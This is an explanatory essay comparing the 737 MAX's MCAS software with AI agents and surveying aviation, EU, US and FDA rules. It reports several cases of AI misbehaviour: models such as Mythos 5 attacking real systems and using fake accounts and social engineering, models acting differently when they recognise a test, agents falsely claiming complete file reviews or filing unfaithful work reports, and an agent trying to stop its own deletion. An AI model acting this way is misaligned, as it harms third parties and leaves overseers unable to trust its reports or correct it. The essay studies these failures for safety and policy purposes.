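Every 737 MAX carried the same software, so every aircraft had the same flaw, which only a bad vane would expose. Copies of an AI model likewise share the same weights. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company. It had the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. Four people given the task might not all have made that assumption.

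The problem can extend beyond one company's product. An airline that distrusted the MAX could fly another type of aircraft, but a customer who changes AI supplier may find the same fault in the new model, as tests of agents' honesty about their own work have shown.

The company that runs a model can correct every copy on its servers at once, but it cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that customers have downloaded.

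### Behaviour during tests

MCAS could not distinguish a simulator session from a flight with passengers. Some AI models can recognize tests and may behave better during them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal calculations to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements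 about being tested have little effect on what they do. The same paper notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

Mythos 5 had the opposite problem: it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In AISI's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

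Newer models did better in Anthropic's replica of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

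MCAS could not distinguish a test from a real flight, so the comparison with AI is weaker here and makes AI look easier to test than it is. Boeing could have fixed its simulator tests by adding the missing alarms, but an AI developer can make a test more realistic and still not know whether the model treated it as a test.

### Asking an agent what it did

The pilots could not ask MCAS why the nose was dropping. An agent usually finishes with a report in plain language, and its user can ask questions. Accurate reports would remove much of the secrecy that made MCAS dangerous, but agents often give false or incomplete ones.

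In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. They then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They ran 12 models on five tasks, 20 times each, but one model refused three of the tasks.

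Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The table shows the results for four of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
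| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Nobody had pressured the agents to lie or obstructed their work.

Reports from real work are also unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from actual programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The change actually discarded every instruction for creating them, and the user found out only when the same errors came back. When users challenged such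 claims, resolving the problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Most of these errors are only a nuisance. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which most conflicts between developers and agents wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage. The danger is greater when nobody would otherwise check, as with an email agent that works overnight.

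Asking an agent to be careful may not help. In an experiment in *The Agent Knew* (2026), a reminder to check the final report against the actions taken increased the number of lies. An agent's answers can also depend on its audience. Mythos 5 more readily admitted that its actions might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic first attributed three of its four incidents to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, but later wrote that the models' own statements had been too weak a basis for that conclusion.

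Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the agent's logged actions. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when it was only asked to find false claims. The detector needs a complete log, which many individual users do not have.

Being able to question an agent does little to weaken the comparison with MCAS, because the agent's answer may be false. A false report can be worse than no report, since a user who reads that an agent has reviewed every file has a reason to stop checking.

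### How others have used the comparison

In the systems-engineering paper *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, Tallam (2025) treats MCAS as an alignment failure, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what people intended. Tallam faults MCAS for relying on one sensor, resisting correction and not allowing for how long pilots take to respond, and concludes that autonomous systems need redundant sensors, controls that people can override and behaviour that operators can predict. The investigators' findings support all of this.

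Other parts of the argument do not fit the aircraft. Tallam describes MCAS both as AI-driven and as a "static rule-based system". Tallam also blames "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal in training and applies it wrongly elsewhere, but MCAS learned nothing. Tallam also recommends that critical systems learn from their errors as they operate. Boeing repaired MCAS without learning, by adding input from a second sensor and stricter fixed limits. Software that changed its own behaviour in flight would have been harder to test and harder for pilots to predict.

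It is also debatable whether MCAS was misaligned at all. If alignment means trying to do what the designers want, MCAS was aligned, because it lowered the nose when its input showed a high angle of attack. On that view, the crashes show that an aligned system can still kill people if its information is wrong. MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections because Boeing had written a rule that made it restart, and it had no aim of its own to defend, though someone could still argue that a system that does this is misaligned whatever its input. Mythos 5's attack on PyPI is a clearer case of misalignment, because nobody had written a rule that made it do that.

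Popular versions of the comparison tend to confuse secrecy with opacity. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) presented the crashes as a glimpse of a future run by opaque algorithms and blamed software that "would not listen". MCAS was secret, but its rules were written down, and publishing a manual page would have ended the secrecy. A language model has no written rules to read, and no manual page can fully describe it.

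*Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023) argues that Boeing's repair after the crashes moved too much control from MCAS to the pilots, and that neither pilots nor software should have full authority when they conflict. This concern is reasonable for AI agents, because an impostor could shut down an agent that obeys every order to stop. It is less convincing for the 737 MAX, because the paper treats MCAS as protection against stalls, whereas the FAA found that the aircraft can fly and land safely without it.

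Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organizations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and are more careful about the limits of the comparison. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how organizations drift towards failure but not how often they do. They concede that the evidence for such drift is complete only after a disaster. They also admit that they treat companies and governments as if they worked alike, though the two face different pressures.

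Barkett and colleagues' most important concession is that physical failures are easier to interpret. Engineers can measure the erosion of a rocket seal, while the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behaviour in an AI model is often unclear. Barkett and colleagues respond that this makes AI more worrying, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That may be true, but the same difficulty makes their claim harder to test.

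AI investigators do have an advantage over aviation investigators, because they can repeat an event far more easily, although they may still struggle to explain it. Investigators could not fly flight 610 again with one fact changed, whereas Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the middle of its attack, change the evidence in front of it and see what it did.

### Whether physics was the root of the failure

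Barkett and colleagues call MCAS "a software patch for a physical design flaw". If the flaw was in the engines and the airframe, an AI product has no equivalent, and the comparison is much weaker.

The repaired 737 MAX flies with the same engines in the same position. Boeing removed the danger mainly by changing what the software did with its inputs and how far it could move the tail. Physics explains why Boeing wanted MCAS and why the crews had so little time, but not why Boeing trusted one vane or expected pilots to respond in four seconds.

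Bergstra and Burgess (2020) reached a similar view from public information in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*. They pointed out that the software may have correctly implemented requirements that were themselves wrong. They also showed that adding a second sensor does not settle what the software should do. If MCAS existed to prevent stalls, it should act when either vane gives a high reading, because missing a real stall would be the worse error. If it existed only to adjust how the controls feel, it should act only when both vanes agree. Engineers have to decide which error matters more before they can write the rule, because sensor data can't settle that question.

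AI developers make assumptions similar to Boeing's. Anthropic assumed in its exercises that the models had no internet connection, as Boeing assumed that a valid signal from the angle-of-attack vane meant a correct angle. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had not thought it clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Boeing had likewise expected trained pilots to react correctly without being told about MCAS. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution, and Boeing's had never combined the false reading with the alarms it triggers.

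The reply therefore explains the cause, but physics still matters to fixing the problem. It kept Boeing's list of things to check short: a vane could read high or low, a pilot could respond late or not at all, and the stabilizer could travel only so far. An agent's developer can write a comparable list for one set of tools and permissions, then test what happens when each assumption is false. Every new tool or account makes the list longer, and the developer has to test the new combinations before relying on the old results.

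## Aircraft certification and the rules for AI products

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft model, a regulator has to accept the manufacturer's evidence that the design is safe. No US federal law requires a company to get such approval before releasing an AI model. However, the FAA certified the 737 MAX with MCAS on board, which weakens the contrast. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed.

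### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original 737 of 1967, on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. With an amended certificate, a manufacturer does not have to prove again that the unchanged parts comply. The FAA's changed product rule generally requires a changed aircraft to meet current safety standards, but it allows older standards for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the current ones would add little safety or be impractical.

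Boeing obtained an exception for the 737 MAX from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts. Many newer airliners have a central display that sorts alerts by urgency, but the 737 MAX does not. The pilots of flights 610 and 302 had to work out which alarm mattered most.

MCAS was new to the 737, so older standards did not exempt it. It passed because the FAA does not examine every system itself. The manufacturer writes the safety analysis, and FAA staff choose which parts to review, usually those that look new or dangerous. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new and had classified a false activation as only a "major" hazard, so FAA staff had little reason to look closely.

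Boeing employees also did much of the approving. US law lets the FAA appoint people outside the agency to check compliance on its behalf. From 2009 the agency let Boeing choose and manage these people under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One employee who checked compliance for the FAA asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. Another agreed in 2017 to put off repairing the AOA DISAGREE alert.

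The FAA has a serious argument for delegating certification work to manufacturers. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design best. An AI regulator would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because governments would have to hire from the companies they regulate.

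Certification still gave the public protections that most AI products lack. The FAA could ground every MAX in the United States, and it kept them grounded for 20 months until Boeing had repaired MCAS. Boeing also had to submit documents that investigators later used to work out who knew what.

### What the 2020 law changed

Parts of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act read like a description of MCAS. A manufacturer must now give the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, changes an airliner's flight path or operates a control needed in flight. It must also report any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it. These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the approval. The FAA must ensure that pilots' manuals describe each such system and what to do when it malfunctions, so an official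 could no longer agree to omit MCAS from the manuals.

The act also requires manufacturers to report any design change that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must set several points during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new. Either requirement, had it existed then, should have caught the increase in MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

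The act requires realistic assumptions about pilot response times. It also bars the FAA from delegating the approval of a critical design feature until the agency has itself reviewed the human factors assumptions behind that feature. Under this rule, an FAA specialist would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption before Boeing's own employees could approve MCAS.

The act kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must approve each employee a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and the law bars managers from interfering with that employee's work. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

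The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritize their actions. Congress later exempted two further versions of the MAX that were going to miss that date. In return, it required Boeing to add a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker and a third source of angle-of-attack data, which software calculates from other sensors. The FAA had declined to require a third source in 2020. The exemption preserved the family's common cockpit, which Boeing had wanted to protect when it kept MCAS out of the manuals.

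### The EU AI Act

The closest AI equivalent to aircraft certification is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by the risk they pose. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are AI safety components in products already covered by their own safety laws, and systems used in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and policing.

| Duty | What it requires | Applies from |
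|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The developer documents the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models also assess serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of AI | The provider makes sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
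| Instructions for high-risk systems | The provider explains the system's abilities, limits and known risks to the organization using it | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging in high-risk systems | The system records events automatically, and the companies keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | A trained person can understand, disregard, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |

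An amendment of May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months in the sensitive areas and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were missing, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only delayed rules that are too demanding for high-risk systems.

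The human oversight duty addresses several weaknesses that the MCAS crashes exposed. It requires that supervisors be able to guard against automation bias and that the system have a stop control that brings it to a safe state. Perez objects that the duty does not specify who may use the control, when they may use it, or what counts as a safe state. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to make systems stoppable in only seven.

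Most high-risk systems will also reach the market on the provider's own assessment, without approval from an outside body. The limited exceptions include some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval. In this respect the act relies on developers more than the FAA relied on Boeing, though national authorities can investigate systems once they are on the market.

Many agents fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that tidies Emily's inbox, even if it can delete everything in it. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business which puts someone else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A company that let a general email agent screen job applications could therefore take on duties that the agent's maker never had.

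The duty to disclose AI is already in force, but users would learn very little about hidden authority from that disclosure, just as pilots would not have learned about MCAS from being told that the 737 MAX contains software.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it could order something like the grounding of the MAX.

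Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under its safety chapter, they commit to updating the risk report they give the Commission when, for example, further training or new tools materially change what a model can do. This is the closest existing rule to the recheck that MCAS never had. However, users do not receive the report, and the kind of change that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would probably be too small to trigger an update.

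### What the United States relies on

The US government has acted on frontier AI mostly through agreements and emergency measures. An executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to create a licensing requirement. A week later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked a known way around the safeguards. Perez points out that the government had published no specific finding of danger. The FAA, by contrast, set out its reasons for the MAX repair and answered public comments on it.

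On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

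Boeing had versions of most of these arrangements before the crashes, including employees whose job was to check safety on the FAA's behalf, but it had no permanent board committee for aerospace safety until September 2019. The accord's effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they report to anyone besides the company that pays them.

In October, the White House's AI task force also told companies to report incidents, a step prompted by the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Such reporting would have shortened the nine days in which Anthropic knew about the false murder tip and the police did not, but not the 72 days before Anthropic knew.

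Evaluators inside the companies could help with that earlier period. According to Perez, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

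These evaluators come from outside the company, whereas Boeing's own staff acted for the regulator. Outsiders who can publish are more likely to expose something like Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But no law requires either company to give them access, and a few people cannot follow every change to every product.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so a false police tip would probably not count as a reportable incident.

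### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July included model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use.

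The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what went wrong with MCAS. Testing before internal use matters because several of the incidents in 2026 happened in companies' own tests, where a rule about releases would not apply. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability would give companies a financial reason to look for behaviour they do not know about, and it would have given the Philadelphia police someone to hold responsible. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

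The bills concentrate on models, but much hidden authority lies in other parts of the product. A licence for a model would not by itself cover a new default in the harness or a rewritten hidden instruction, so a regulator could approve the model and never see the setting that lets an agent delete files without asking.

The table shows how current and scheduled rules would treat an MCAS-like feature in an AI product. It includes the 2020 aircraft law for comparison.

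| Rule | Must the developer disclose the feature? | Would users learn when it acts? | Does a change need a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft law of 2020 | Yes, to the FAA and in pilots' manuals | Not necessarily | Yes, if it materially alters what the manufacturer submitted |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, to the organization using the system | Later, from the log | Yes, if it is substantial and the provider did not plan for it |
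| AI Act, disclosure of AI | No, only that the product is AI | No | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly, to the Commission and to companies that build on the model | No | Under the code of practice, if the change is material |
| California's frontier AI law | Only in a general public report | No | A new report, if the change is substantial |
| White House accord | Only if an auditor finds it and can report it | No | The published deadlines include none |

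None of these rules requires a notice at the moment the feature acts. Even the repaired MCAS alerts pilots when it shuts down but not when it moves the tail. For AI products, the gap would be easy to close with a rule requiring a visible notice whenever a product switches to a weaker model, deliberately limits an answer or takes an action the user did not approve. Such notices are technically feasible, as Fable 5 has shown one for its fallbacks since its launch.

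### Approving changes before they happen

Certification works badly for products that change every few weeks because a full review could take longer than the time between updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with medical software. The maker of a medical device normally has to apply again before making a significant change, which discouraged companies from retraining AI software as new patient data came in. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so that the company can make the planned changes without a new application.

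In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker for a plan that describes each planned change, gives a protocol for making it, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. The protocol covers the data for retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how the maker will release it. The FDA also expects the maker to tell users that the software may change and, after each update, what changed.

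The FDA has used the example of software that watches intensive-care patients and warns of a sudden decline. The plan might allow retraining that reduces false alarms, as long as the software still catches at least as many real emergencies. The maker would have to apply again if it later wanted to claim that the software could predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, because the plan did not cover that use.

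Boeing's original description of MCAS, which limited it to 0.6 degrees and to high speed, could have worked as such a plan. Engineers could then have tuned the software within those limits. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees and extending operation to low speeds would have fallen outside the plan and triggered a new review.

Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. This rule also starts in December 2027.

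### What a plan for a general-purpose model would have to specify

Every part of an FDA plan depends on knowing what the device is for, which is where a general-purpose model causes trouble.

| Part of the plan | Intensive-care software | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn of sudden decline in one group of patients | Whatever users ask, in any subject |
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new patient records | Weights, hidden instructions, effort setting, router, memory, harness |
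| Test | Missed emergencies and false alarms on past records | Many behaviours, including some nobody has thought of |
| Pass mark | No more missed emergencies than before | Few agreed limits for flattery, false reports or unauthorized actions |
| Outside the plan | A new group of patients or a new claim | Unclear, since users add tools and accounts themselves |

Changing a model in one area can also affect its behavior in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it became hostile on other subjects, which a plan that tested only coding would have missed. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's own release tests. A developer would therefore have to repeat a very broad set of tests after even a narrow change, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

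Showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes the wrong thing in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. With the 286 tasks in AuthorizationBench, the tester would have to run each task about 105 times, and would still learn little about tasks outside the set. Aircraft engineers establish the rarest failure rates by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the rate for the whole, rather than by flying an airliner for a billion hours. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so a developer cannot calculate its failure rate this way.

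Responsibility for an AI product is also divided among the company that trains the model, sometimes a second company that builds the product around it, and the user, who decides which accounts to connect. The FDA, by contrast, deals with one manufacturer that controls the device. A model developer could promise that a new version passes its tests without knowing that a customer has given the old version permission to move money.

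Urgent security fixes cannot wait for a long test programme, so the plan could allow them immediately, with full testing afterwards, if they only remove abilities or tighten a filter. Even these fixes have risks, since the classifier at the Mythic Society blocked the agent's attempts to stop its own deletion.

A plan is much easier to write for a particular product than for a model. For Emily's email agent, it could let the agent read and label messages freely and delete them only after she approves, but never send them. The company could change the model, the instructions or the harness whenever the new combination passed a fixed set of tests on sample inboxes, including very large ones. Any change that let the agent delete or send without asking would fall outside the plan and need a new review and Emily's consent. The company would release each update to a few users first and keep the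 previous version ready to restore.

Such a plan would not have caught every bug. Anthropic's reasoning bug passed several kinds of test, so a plan with the same tests would have missed it. But the bug made Claude Code forgetful without giving it new permissions. If the limits on its authority were enforced outside the model, a forgetful email agent could label Emily's messages badly but could not delete them without her approval.
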